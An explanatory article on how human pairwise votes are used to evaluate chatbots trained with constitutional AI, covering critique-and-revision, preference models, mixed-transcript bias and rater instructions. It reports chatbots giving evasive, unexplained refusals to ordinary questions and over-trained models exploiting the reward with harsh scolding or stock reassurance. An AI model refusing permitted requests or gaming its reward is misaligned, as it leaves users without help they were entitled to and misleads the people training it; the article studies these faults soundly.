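# Human comparison tests in constitutional AI training: how pairwise votes are used to judge whether a chatbot is improving

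## Constitutional training and the human test at its end

Constitutional training shapes a chatbot's behaviour by having an AI system do much of the judging that earlier methods left to people. The developer writes a constitution, a list of principles for how the chatbot should behave. A language model then criticises, revises and compares answers according to that list, and the developer uses its output as training material. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022).

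After training had produced several candidate chatbots, paid raters talked to two of them at once and picked the better answer at each turn. The researchers converted those picks into a score for each candidate. What researchers can conclude from the votes depends a good deal on how the candidates were trained, particularly on how much human judgement had already gone into them.

The 2022 constitution had sixteen instructions for criticising and rewriting answers and another sixteen for choosing between them, all of which the researchers acknowledged picking in a fairly ad hoc way. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company has replaced standalone principles with a long document that gives reasons. Claude uses this document to write training conversations and, as an AI system did in 2022, to rank possible responses. The document itself, *Claude's Constitution*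 (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), generally favours good judgement over strict rules but keeps a small set of absolute prohibitions.

### Answer, critique, revision

Bai and colleagues began with a helpful-only model, meaning a chatbot trained on human comparison labels for helpfulness alone. Such a model follows instructions well, including instructions it ought to refuse. Their worked example is a user who wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model cheerfully recommends an app for the purpose. (The app does not exist.)

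In the same conversation, the researchers then asked the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its last answer. In the wifi case, the model replied that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers then asked it to rewrite the answer accordingly, and the revised version advised strongly against the idea and warned of legal trouble. They discarded the first answer and the critique, and joined the revised answer to the original question as if the chatbot had replied that way from the start.

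The result has the same form as the original exchange, so the procedure can run again on its own output. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each question, drawing a principle at random each time.

The critiques varied in quality. In a published sample about stealing from a grocery store, the second critique was that the answer was perfect, and the fourth was that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. The first revision still removed most of the harm in almost every case, and later revisions changed little. For larger models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked about equally well, at least by an automated score. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

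The next step was fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. The researchers took a pretrained language model, which had learned only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on the revisions from all four rounds. They also included the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful. A model trained this way should answer the wifi question straight away with something like the revision, but its main purpose was to provide a sensible starting point for the next stage.

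### From AI choices to a reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same question. For example, one answer to the wifi question might be a bare "I can't help with that", while the other might decline, explain the privacy problem and suggest asking the neighbour for the password. An AI judge, a language model that chooses between answers in place of a person, receives the conversation, both answers and one of sixteen principles, drawn at random. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

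The researchers labelled each comparison with the probabilities that the AI judge assigned to the two options. If the judge gave the bare refusal 0.3 and the explained refusal 0.7, those numbers became the label. These graded labels led to much better results than labels that recorded only the winner. In a variant of the method, the AI judge first wrote out its reasoning, which tended to push its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues then restricted the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, because otherwise the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

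The comparisons then trained a preference model. This is a model that learns from past comparisons to predict which answer a judge will prefer. It takes a conversation ending in an answer and returns a single number, and only the gap between two such numbers means anything. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper from April 2022 whose procedure the constitutional work reused, give the relation as

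P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the two refusals have equal scores, the model predicts that each will win half the time. If the explained refusal scores one point higher than the bare one, its predicted win rate is 73 per cent, and with a two-point lead it is 88 per cent.

The last step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The chatbot answers a question, the preference model scores the answer, and the training procedure uses that score as the reward, adjusting the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The constitutional runs drew on a pool of nearly 1.3 million prompts, so a model has to do the scoring. A small penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from its starting point, but Bai, Jones and their co-authors set it so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.

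### Which labels came from people

Bai and colleagues wrote in their 2022 abstract that they trained a harmless assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". The AI judge supplied the comparisons for harmlessness, but people supplied those for helpfulness, and a single preference model learned from both. Readers often shorten the quotation to "without human labels", which wrongly implies that people labeled nothing.

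| Ingredient | Who supplied it | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Questions meant to provoke harmful answers | People | 42,496 |
| Further questions of that kind | A language model | 140,335 |
| Ordinary requests for help | People | 135,296 |
| Comparisons labelled for helpfulness | People | 135,296 |
| Comparisons labelled for harmlessness | The AI judge | 182,831 |

Human choices made up more than two fifths of the comparisons behind the reward. The helpful-only model that wrote the first answers, critiques and revisions had also learned from human votes on helpfulness. The researchers wrote the principles and a handful of worked examples to show the models what a critique or a choice should look like. Bai and colleagues did not use human labels for harm to train the constitutional chatbots, but they did use them to help measure progress, scoring the successive revisions with preference models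 trained only on human votes.

Constitutional training removed the crowdworker (a rater hired through an online work platform) who reads two answers and marks one as more harmful. A particular reason Bai and colleagues wanted to remove that step was that their earlier chatbot, trained on such labels, often gave evasive answers, in which it refused to discuss a subject and didn't explain why. When asked why prisons hold so many Black and Brown people, it apologised and said it could not respond. The researchers traced this evasiveness to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions.

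The final test naturally compares the constitutional chatbot with that earlier kind, the human-feedback model, which is trained on human comparison labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two differ in who labelled the harm and in where reinforcement learning began. The constitutional chatbot started from the model already fine-tuned on revisions, while the human-feedback model started from a plain pretrained one. If raters prefer the constitutional chatbot, they are judging the result of its whole training process, so their votes alone are not enough to attribute the difference to the AI judge.

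### Why there are many versions to choose from

Training changes a model gradually, and researchers save its state at intervals. Each saved state is a version, which papers also call a snapshot. Versions can come from different points in training or from different training methods. In the constitutional study, Bai and colleagues had raters judge 24 versions, including helpful-only, human-feedback and constitutional models of several sizes and at several stages of training.

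The last version of a run may not be the best, even though it has had the most training and usually has the highest reward. Reinforcement learning improves whatever the preference model measures, and past some point the easiest gains may come from habits that the preference model scores too highly. Bai and colleagues saw this in their own constitutional models. With too much training, the models became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or attached stock reassurance to most of their replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". An over-trained version might still refuse to help someone get into the neighbour's wifi, but add a scolding or reassurance that makes the refusal no safer.

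The April paper records a similar episode from a project that used human labels throughout. Many early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai, Jones and their co-authors concluded that they had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Flatly refusing a harmful question is easy to learn and already scores well, whereas being useful takes more skill.

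"Best" also needs a criterion. As a helpful-only model gets better at following instructions, it becomes more willing to follow dangerous ones. Its final version may be both the most helpful of the run and among the most harmful. The researchers therefore collected separate votes on helpfulness and harmlessness, so a version can rise on one scale while falling on the other.

### Why people vote at the end

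A human test is needed because the reward predicts what people think of the answers rather than measuring it. In constitutional training, that prediction is also indirect. For harmlessness, the preference model imitates the choices of an AI judge, which applied a one-sentence principle to pairs of answers. The judge can misapply the principle, the preference model can mispredict the judge's choice, and the principle may leave out something people care about. Reinforcement learning can raise the reward by exploiting any of these errors.

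The helpfulness part of the reward is closer to human opinion because it is based on real votes, but those votes were on answers from older models. As the chatbot improves, its answers look less like the ones people judged, and the preference model has to extrapolate. Bai and colleagues had already found in April 2022 that preference models become less reliable at high scores, so that "higher rewards do not necessarily imply better performance". A rising reward shows that the optimisation is working, but not whether people find the answers better.

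A developer could check the reward against another preference model trained on different votes. The April team did this because it is quick and cheap, but acknowledged that two models trained on the same kind of data can miss the same problems. They proposed a more rigorous test in which crowdworkers directly compare versions from several points in a run, including the starting point. They called the result a "true" score, and in their own runs it did not match the preference model's prediction. This test is more expensive because every new set of versions needs new human votes.

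The test predates both of these training studies. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built the chat window with two answers side by side and used it to gather about 6,000 comparisons. They compared language models of different sizes, most of them steered by a long sample of polite and helpful dialogue and none yet trained with reinforcement learning. In April 2022 Bai, Jones and their co-authors applied the same test to chatbots in the middle of training, which they replaced with new ones roughly every week for about five weeks. They also added the votes to the training data, so the same votes were used both to train the models and to evaluate them.

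The constitutional study of December 2022 used the same procedure, with 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, and kept the test conversations separate from the training ones. The harmlessness vote also mattered more than before. In April, people's opinions about harm had shaped the reward from the beginning, so the final vote partly checked whether the chatbot had learned what earlier raters had taught it. The constitutional chatbots had learned about harm from an AI judge and about a page of principles, so the final test was the first time that human choices between their answers were used to judge harm.

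## How one comparison is made

A rater opens a chat window and asks for, say, a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Two answers appear, labeled A and B, one from each version of the chatbot. The rater reads both and picks the better one. That answer stays in the conversation as the chatbot's reply, the other is dropped, and the rater writes the next message, perhaps asking for a firmer tone. Both versions then answer from the same transcript, and the rater chooses again.

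Each of those choices is a pairwise comparison, in which one rater chooses between two versions' answers to the same message, with the same conversation leading up to both. Askell and colleagues usually got three to five comparisons from a conversation, and Bai and colleagues reported about four in April 2022. At that rate, the 8,135 harmlessness votes in the constitutional study came from roughly 2,000 conversations, and votes from the same conversation are not independent.

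Raters write the whole human side of each conversation, so no two are the same, and their votes also affect where a conversation goes. When Bai and colleagues collected the training data on harm for their April paper, they had raters pick the more harmful answer at each turn. The conversation continued from that answer and tended to get worse. The researchers wanted this because it let raters fully trick the models. In the constitutional test, raters chose the better answer instead, which steers the conversation away from harm. If one version gives a harmful answer and loses the vote to the other's refusal, the conversation continues from the refusal.

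### Position and speed

Some raters may lean towards whichever answer is on the left, or labelled A. Askell and colleagues therefore randomised which version appeared in which position, which spreads the effect evenly between the versions but doesn't remove it. Suppose one vote in ten goes to A regardless of content, and a version would otherwise win 70 per cent of the time. Its win rate would be 73 per cent if it were always in position A, and 63 per cent if it were always in position B. With random positions it would be 68 per cent, which is slightly too close to even but favours neither version.

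The researchers also made text appear on both sides at the speed of the slower model, which partly hid which model was which. The models in that study ranged from about 200 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A small model can write much faster than a large one, so a rater could otherwise learn to recognise it by its pace.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users of the company's chat application tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, although impatience might be expected to favour the faster model. The company suspects that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but says another factor may explain the pattern.

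### A transcript with two authors

Both versions answer the same message after the same conversation. But from the second turn on, that conversation includes an earlier answer that only one of them wrote, and by the third turn it may include answers from both.

Suppose two versions are evenly matched and each turn is a coin toss. By the fourth message the transcript holds three chatbot answers, and three times out of four they come from a mixture of the two versions. If one version wins 80 per cent of turns, all three answers come from the weaker version in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. Raters are then judging the weaker version almost entirely on how well it continues the stronger version's conversation.

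An invented example shows how a fault can disappear this way. A rater has £200 for a birthday party and wants the chatbot to keep track of the money. The hall costs £60. Both versions say £140 is left, and the rater picks version A's answer because it is friendlier. The cake costs £35. Version A wrongly says £115 is left, while version B correctly says £105, so B wins. The food costs £55. Version A starts from the correct £105 in the transcript and gets £50. B gets £50 too, but A wins because it adds a tip about buying in bulk. After another £45 for drinks, both versions say £5 is left, and A wins again on tone. When the rater asks about a £12 set of candles, both say it is too expensive.

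Version A has won three of the first four votes. On its own, it would have carried its mistake forward, reporting £60 after the food and £15 after the drinks, then approving the candles and leaving the rater £7 over budget. Because the rater chose version B's correct answer, the conversation continued from the right total, and A lost only one vote for an error that would have spoiled the whole conversation. Mixing both versions' answers in one transcript can also lead to the wrong version losing votes. If the rater had missed the mistake and chosen A's answer about the cake, B would have had to continue from the wrong total and might have lost later votes because of it.

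The votes measure which version writes the better next reply to a given conversation. That version may not produce the better conversation overall when a model's own earlier words affect what it does later.

Models often make more mistakes when the conversation already contains their earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task much like the party budget. At each turn, the model looked up a number and added it to a running total. The researchers then edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and correcting the whole history raised its accuracy. A better rival model corrects the history in a similar way each time it wins a vote. Larger models were no less prone to the effect, but models that reason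 before answering were mostly unaffected, so an arithmetic mistake is a weaker example of the problem for them.

Other faults still build up in recent systems. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) describes 18 models that answer questions about videos over several turns. The models dropped a wrong answer 61.5 per cent of the time after stating it once, but only 23.5 per cent of the time after repeating it for four or more turns. Some of that difference arises because harder questions produce longer runs of mistakes.

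The constitutional test involved this kind of fault. In December 2022 Bai and colleagues reported that their earlier human-feedback model, after meeting an objectionable question, could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. When that model was compared with a constitutional chatbot, each explained refusal that won a vote kept an evasive answer out of the transcript. This may have prevented the human-feedback model from falling into the pattern. If so, the votes understate how much worse it would have been if people had talked to it alone.

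Askell and colleagues warned in a 2021 footnote of subtle biases, since weaker models might do badly early in a conversation and so limit what could happen later.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of what happens when one model takes over a conversation from another. One model wrote every chatbot turn except the last, and a second model wrote the last. The researchers compared the result with how the second model did when it had written every turn itself. They tested all 72 possible handovers among nine models, each on 200 conversations from each of two automatically scored tests.

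One test asks models to satisfy a growing list of instructions over three turns, such as using certain keywords or staying under a length limit. In this test, the handover changed success rates by between a loss of 8 percentage points and a gain of 13. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the largest gain, when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly 8 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano. In the other test, on questions about a passage of text, results shifted by up to about 4 points. Some 18 handovers in the first test and 16 in the second had statistically significant effects at the 95 per cent level, where chance alone would produce three or four.

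If a weak model does better after a strong model's answers, mixed transcripts will tend to make two versions look more alike than they are. It is hard to say how far this applied to the constitutional test. Successive versions from one training run share most of their habits, and in the passage test Khraishi and colleagues found almost no effect when one GPT-5 model took over from another. In the instruction test, however, GPT-5-nano scored about 10 points higher when it followed the larger GPT-5 models, so belonging to the same family does little to prevent the effect when versions differ a lot in ability. Khraishi and colleagues also used automatic scoring and replaced every earlier chatbot answer, whereas a rater's choices usually leave a mix of answers from both versions.

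### Other ways to collect a judgement

Researchers can avoid mixed transcripts by giving each version its own conversation. A person can then choose between two complete conversations, or see only one version and rate it after each answer or at the end.

| Method | What the rater judges | When | Whose earlier answers the version continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, by turn | Two answers to the same message | After every message | Either version's |
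| Pairwise, by conversation | Two whole conversations | Once | Its own |
| One model, by turn | One answer | After every message | Its own |
| One model, at the end | One whole conversation | Once | Its own |

Anthropic has also used the last method. In earlier experiments on provoking harmful behaviour, a rater talked to a single model, then scored from 0 to 4 how far they had succeeded in getting something harmful out of it. Bai and colleagues drew on these experiments for an additional measure of harm.

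Each alternative has a drawback. Raters who judge a whole conversation can consider repetition and contradiction, but as *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) points out, their verdict doesn't show which answer pleased or annoyed the user. Rating a single model requires the rater to keep a stable scale in mind, and people are better at choosing between two things than at scoring either one consistently.

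### Five methods on the same chatbots

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried all these methods on the same models. The study is still unusually useful for that reason, though it is best read as history because the models, from Facebook's BlenderBot project, are primitive by current standards.

The main model, BlenderBot 3B, had 2.7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned (trained further) on dialogue. The researchers compared it with three others. The first was the same model without its minimum answer length of 20 tokens (word fragments). The second had the same fine-tuning but only 90 million parameters. The third was about the same size as BlenderBot 3B but was trained only on Reddit posts, without the fine-tuning on dialogue.

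Crowdworkers played an assigned character, opened with "Hi!" and exchanged six turns with the chatbot. Depending on the test, they chose which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human, or which was more interesting. In the turn-by-turn version, they also had to explain each choice in writing. For the whole-conversation method, crowdworkers read two finished conversations between other people and the models. A fifth method replaced these conversations with "self-chats", in which each model talked to itself.

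The percentages below are BlenderBot 3B's win rates.

| Contrast and question | Pairwise, by turn | Pairwise, whole conversation | Pairwise, self-chat | One model, by turn | One model, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: preference | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| Length: human | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
| Length: interesting | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| Size: preference | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
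| Size: human | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| Size: interesting | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| Fine-tuning: preference | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning: human | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
| Fine-tuning: interesting | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

The gap between 93 and 70 per cent for preference in the fine-tuning contrast overstates the difference between turn-by-turn and whole-conversation voting. The turn-by-turn column shows the percentage of conversations in which a model won most of turns two to six. BlenderBot 3B won 82 per cent of the individual votes in those turns, and 80 per cent across all six. If the five votes were independent, a model with an 82 per cent chance of winning each one would win the majority about 96 per cent of the time, so the counting rule alone could explain the rise to 93. It is fairer to compare the model's 80 per cent of single votes with its 70 per cent of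 whole-conversation votes. A difference remains, and it is larger for sounding human, where the figures are 81 and 54 per cent.

Smith and colleagues think the Reddit model's replies often made little sense in context. That would be obvious to someone who had just typed a message, but easier to miss when reading someone else's finished conversation. The written explanations fit this account, since people who chose BlenderBot 3B used words such as "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges". Preference for it also grew from 70 per cent on the first turn to 89 per cent on the sixth, so mixed transcripts didn't erase a difference this large. Early turns are mostly greetings, which may be why they separated the models less.

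In the length contrast, the two models differed only in minimum answer length. BlenderBot 3B won 73 to 85 per cent of the votes when raters saw the answers side by side, but only 52 to 65 per cent when they rated one model at a time. A person talking to a single chatbot has no other answer to compare, whereas the side-by-side display makes the longer answer obvious. If raters prefer long answers, the display magnifies that preference, and a developer could mistake the result for a large improvement when ordinary users would barely notice a difference.

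BlenderBot 3B and its smaller relative came out close to even by most methods, and a rating at the end of the conversation separated them best. In the turn-by-turn test, BlenderBot 3B won only 26 per cent of first-turn preference votes, apparently because it was much less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". The researchers dropped the first turn partly because a missing greeting would affect a sixth of the evidence in a six-turn conversation.

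No method was best for every pair of models, because the pairs differed in different ways. Replies that ignore the previous message can be seen turn by turn, while a slight difference in general quality may appear only over a whole conversation. When raters scored a single model at the end, later turns seemed to count more towards the score, and results varied more between batches of ratings. Smith and colleagues also tried combining turn-by-turn votes with self-chat votes at a ratio of one to five. The combination did reasonably well on the length comparison but reached only 69 per cent for preference in the fine-tuning comparison.

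It is hard to call any of these methods the best. The researchers expected BlenderBot 3B to be better and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. They also chose which turns to count, and how to count them, partly based on what separated the models most. A method that exaggerates the appeal of long answers would score well by that standard. The researchers also acknowledge that three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule.

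### Comparisons with newer models

Recent studies of human preference have used both kinds of pairwise test. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models using votes on whole conversations from 23,404 participants. Each participant typed into a single box that sent the same message to two models, and voted after at least three turns. *HAL* (2026), a smaller project on making chatbots seem more human, required at least two turns with each chatbot before a vote.

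In separate conversations, if one model gives a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, the natural follow-up questions will differ, and soon the participant is comparing two different discussions. Sending both models identical messages solves this problem, but every message then has to suit both conversations, so a participant can't easily pursue something that only one model said. Whole conversations can still miss faults that build slowly. The median conversation had six turns, which Petrova and colleagues say is too short to capture decline over a long dialogue.

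They also found that 65 per cent of votes on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10 per cent of votes on the overall winner. People who choose their own topics seldom raise anything that would test a model's safety. Having raters try to provoke harmful responses, as in the constitutional study, helps with this, but longer conversations do not.

Scale AI uses the turn-by-turn method during ordinary chats. Its application occasionally shows the user a second answer from a rival model, and the winning answer stays in the conversation. The transcript is therefore mixed, and the comparison is also uneven, because one model may have written much of the conversation so far and the other none of it. To account for this, the company's ranking formula includes a term for which model was already in use. The term adjusts for an average advantage or disadvantage, but the handover experiments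 suggest that the effect depends on which two models are compared.

GPT-5 ranked low in these mid-chat comparisons despite doing well on standard tests of ability. To check whether interrupting real conversations had caused this, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* team later asked annotators to write prompts specifically for evaluating GPT-5, and collected 846 comparisons. GPT-5 still lost most of its votes against 11 of 12 opponents, so the interruptions were probably not the cause.

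These newer studies support part of what Smith and colleagues found. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that skill over several turns is distinct from skill at answering a single message, although an AI judge made its comparisons. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, includes human judgements of both individual turns and whole conversations, an approach the 2022 results support. But none of these studies has human voters use the competing methods to compare the same pairs of current models, so they can't confirm which method best detects each kind of difference. The choice of method probably matters most when two versions are close. In the 2022 comparison of model sizes, BlenderBot 3B narrowly lost on preference when people voted turn by turn, but won 60 per cent of the time when they rated each model at the end.

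## What raters are told to prefer

Raters in these tests vote on helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, a rater asks the chatbot for advice, editing or any other help it can give in text, and picks the more helpful answer at each turn. In the harmlessness task, the rater tries to get the chatbot to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery or use toxic language. Researchers call this red teaming. A harmlessness vote therefore compares how two versions of the chatbot respond to deliberate attempts to make them misbehave.

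The two criteria often conflict. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues trained some preference models on votes from one task and tested them on votes from the other, where they did much worse than chance. That makes sense, because a model that has learned to favour whichever answer does what the user wants will favour the one that helps with the robbery. The researchers also suggested that raters in the helpfulness task try requests that only look bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of swearing as a friendly one, to show more precisely where the two criteria conflict.

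### How far raters interpreted the words

In 2021, Askell and colleagues outlined what they meant by "helpful" and "harmless." A helpful chatbot clearly attempts the task, as concisely as it can, and asks for any details it needs. A harmless one avoids offensive and discriminatory language, politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts, and takes care when giving sensitive advice. They acknowledged that people and cultures differ about what counts as harmful.

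In April 2022, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". They hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller set checked more closely.

The researchers told raters in the helpfulness task to choose the more helpful and honest answer, and gave them worked examples. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. The researchers marked down a reply with an invented statistic about pet owners, and one in which the chatbot claimed to have consulted its son Cody, the family's expert on animals. They also told raters that the chatbot should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so the helpfulness criterion already included some harmlessness.

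For harmlessness, the instructions mainly covered what raters should attempt, which was to get the chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a fuller account of Anthropic's red teaming, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explain that they deliberately left "harmful" undefined because the concept is complex and subjective.

Later suggestions to regular raters broadened the meaning of "harmful" further. One was to ask nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, and see whether the chatbot accepted the premise. Another was to ask for vital information and treat factual mistakes, or at least confident ones, as harmful. A rater who followed this advice might vote against a wrong answer about a medicine, while another rater in the same task was looking only for insults and help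 with crime.

Leaving harm undefined is still common. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition.

### Why evasive refusals did well in April 2022

Crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers partly because of how Bai and colleagues collected their April training votes. Raters picked the more harmful answer at each turn, and the other one counted as preferred. A reply such as "I can't answer that" does very well under this rule because it contains almost nothing a rater could call harmful.

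The researchers wanted a chatbot that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they informally called a "hostage negotiator". The raters' votes were poorly suited to training this behavior because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer. After the first turn, the training data had many examples of what to avoid but few of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

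The researchers probably made this worse by discarding votes in which raters indicated the weakest level of preference. If a rater saw little difference between a curt refusal and a thoughtful one, that comparison wasn't used to train the preference model.

In early experiments, the researchers asked raters to provoke bad behaviour from the chatbot and choose the less harmful answer. Some raters found this combination confusing and made mistakes. The constitutional test in December 2022 gave raters the same two tasks, so its votes may contain some of the same mistakes.

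### The new instruction

For the December tests, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one when the two were equally harmless. The instruction applied only to these tests, so it did not affect the older votes from which the human-feedback model had learned about harm.

In the wifi example, version A refuses with "I can't help with that," while version B declines, explains the privacy problem and suggests asking for the password. A rater following the April instruction has to pick the more harmful answer, even though neither does any harm. The choice may be close to random, or the rater may vote against B because it is longer and contains more to object to. A rater following the December instruction should prefer B.

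The choice is harder if B's explanation also mentions that break-ins often succeed because people never change the default password, which is a small hint to a would-be intruder. The April instruction now counts clearly against B, but the result under the December instruction depends on how much the rater minds the hint.

| Curt refusal compared with | Better answer under the April instruction | Better answer under the December instruction |
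|---|---|---|
| An explained refusal | No clear winner | The explained refusal |
| An explained refusal containing a small hint | The curt refusal | Depends on the rater |
| Working instructions for the break-in | The curt refusal | The curt refusal |

Bai and colleagues describe the December instruction in three slightly different ways. One description requires the two answers to be "equally harmless", another requires them to be "similarly harmless", and the third applies the preference for explanations to harmless answers generally. A strict rater would vote against the hint, while a more relaxed one might decide that both answers were harmless enough and vote for the explanation. How often the instruction decided a vote therefore depends partly on how close in harmlessness raters thought the two answers had to be.

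### What happened to the scores

In April, the helpful-only model scored far below the human-feedback model on harmlessness, but in December the gap was much smaller. Bai and colleagues believe the new instruction lowered the human-feedback model's score and raised the helpful-only model's.

In a hypothetical example of how this could happen, raters send both models 100 provocative messages. On 40 of them, the helpful-only model gives a harmful answer and the human-feedback model refuses, so the human-feedback model wins under either instruction. On the other 60, both answers are harmless, but the human-feedback model is evasive 30 times while the helpful-only model engages with the subject. If raters split the harmless pairs evenly, as they might under the April instruction, the human-feedback model wins 70 votes. Under the December instruction, it loses the 30 comparisons where it was evasive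 and wins half of the other 30, for 55 votes in total. Its lead shrinks from 40 votes to 10 even though neither model has changed.

The same arithmetic could also explain why, in the December results, the human-feedback model's harmlessness score unexpectedly fell late in training. If further training made this invented model evasive on all 60 harmless pairs, it would win only 40 votes and lose overall to a model that had given 40 harmful answers, without having become any more harmful itself. Bai and colleagues suspect that growing evasiveness caused the real decline.

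The helpful-only model's harmlessness score also fell late in training, but the paper gives a different reason. That model was probably becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. Because both scores fell, the votes alone don't show which model was becoming more dangerous.

Harmlessness scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable. They wouldn't be comparable even without the new instruction, because only the differences between scores within one test are meaningful. Between April and December, the researchers also switched to improved pretrained models, dropped an early training step, and moved the tests from the hiring platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork to another company, Surge AI.

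A new group of raters could change the result even if they followed the same instruction. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) found that crowdworkers got better at provoking unsafe replies with practice, both within and across sessions. They also found signs that the people who chose to continue differed from those who didn't. More experienced raters might provoke more harmful replies from the same chatbot, which would probably hurt a helpful-only model's results most.

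In April, Bai and colleagues had already noticed smaller gaps between scores than in the 2021 tests. They mainly blamed a change in how the models generated text, but thought that different raters, or raters who had become used to better chatbots, might have contributed. The new instruction is a plausible explanation for the smaller gap in December, and the researchers had good reason to expect its effect. To measure it, they would have needed the same raters to judge the same versions under both instructions.

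### Whether the criterion favours the method

One stated aim of constitutional training was to get rid of evasive answers. Bai and colleagues trained chatbots to explain their refusals, then told raters to prefer chatbots that did so. The human-feedback model, by contrast, was trained on votes that favoured evasion, then judged by raters who were told to mark evasion down. It is odd for evasiveness to lower a harmlessness score, since the researchers themselves call evasive responses "completely harmless".

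The criterion has a reasonable defence, since evasion is a defect in a chatbot. Someone who asks why prisons hold so many Black and Brown people deserves more than an apology, and a refusal without reasons doesn't tell the user what the problem was. In April the researchers had already described explained refusals as better and planned to collect votes for the best available answer, so they hadn't invented the criterion to suit their results. In December they disclosed the new instruction and discussed its likely effects on the scores. The instruction was meant to apply only when answers were about equally harmless, so it shouldn't have helped a dangerous answer beat a safe one.

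This defence gives good reasons to care about evasion, but weaker reasons to combine it with harm in a single vote. Raters could have answered separate questions about which reply was more harmful and which handled the request better. Readers could then have seen how much of the constitutional models' advantage came from each.

The comparison also lacks a human-feedback model trained on new human votes collected under the December instruction. If such a model had performed as well as the constitutional ones, the better criterion would explain much of the improvement that might otherwise be credited to the AI judge. The constitutional models may well have been better chatbots, but people could perhaps have trained an equally good one by voting for explained refusals from the start.

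The criterion can change the result even when the answers stay the same. In a recent study, Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier classified 4.4 per cent of Llama 2's answers as harmful and 1.9 per cent of Llama 3's. OpenAI's moderation tool classified 3.5 per cent of Llama 2's answers as harmful and 7.7 per cent of Llama 3's. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The study's first author, serving as a human annotator, found little difference between the models.

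The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator had not counted as harmful, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons. The tool is given only the answer, not the request, and it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb. Its bias is therefore roughly the opposite of the December instruction's, since a chatbot that names the danger can score worse than one that says only "I can't help with that". Wan and colleagues suggest that researchers report results from more than one evaluator.

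### The absolute harmfulness score

The constitutional study included a second measure of harm, which didn't use the instruction about evasiveness. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict the 0-to-4 ratings from the earlier red-teaming experiments, in which crowdworkers scored their own success at making a single model misbehave. They then picked 64 provocative prompts by hand, all kept out of training, and averaged the predicted ratings over 256 answers to each, or 16,384 answers for each version.

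On this measure, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the human-feedback model and both constitutional models, with and without written reasoning by the AI judge, became progressively less harmful.

The predicted harmfulness scores support the researchers' explanation of why both models lost votes. The helpful-only model's predicted harmfulness rose as it lost votes, so it probably was becoming more dangerous. The human-feedback model's predicted harmfulness kept falling, as expected if raters were penalising it for being evasive.

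The result also partly weakens the objection that the criterion favoured constitutional training, because that training reduced predicted harm even on a scale with no extra credit for explanations. The scale may even have favoured evasive models. Ganguli and colleagues tested chatbots that wrote 16 answers and kept the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. By the crowdworkers' ratings, these chatbots were the hardest to provoke into harmful answers, apparently because they tended to be evasive.

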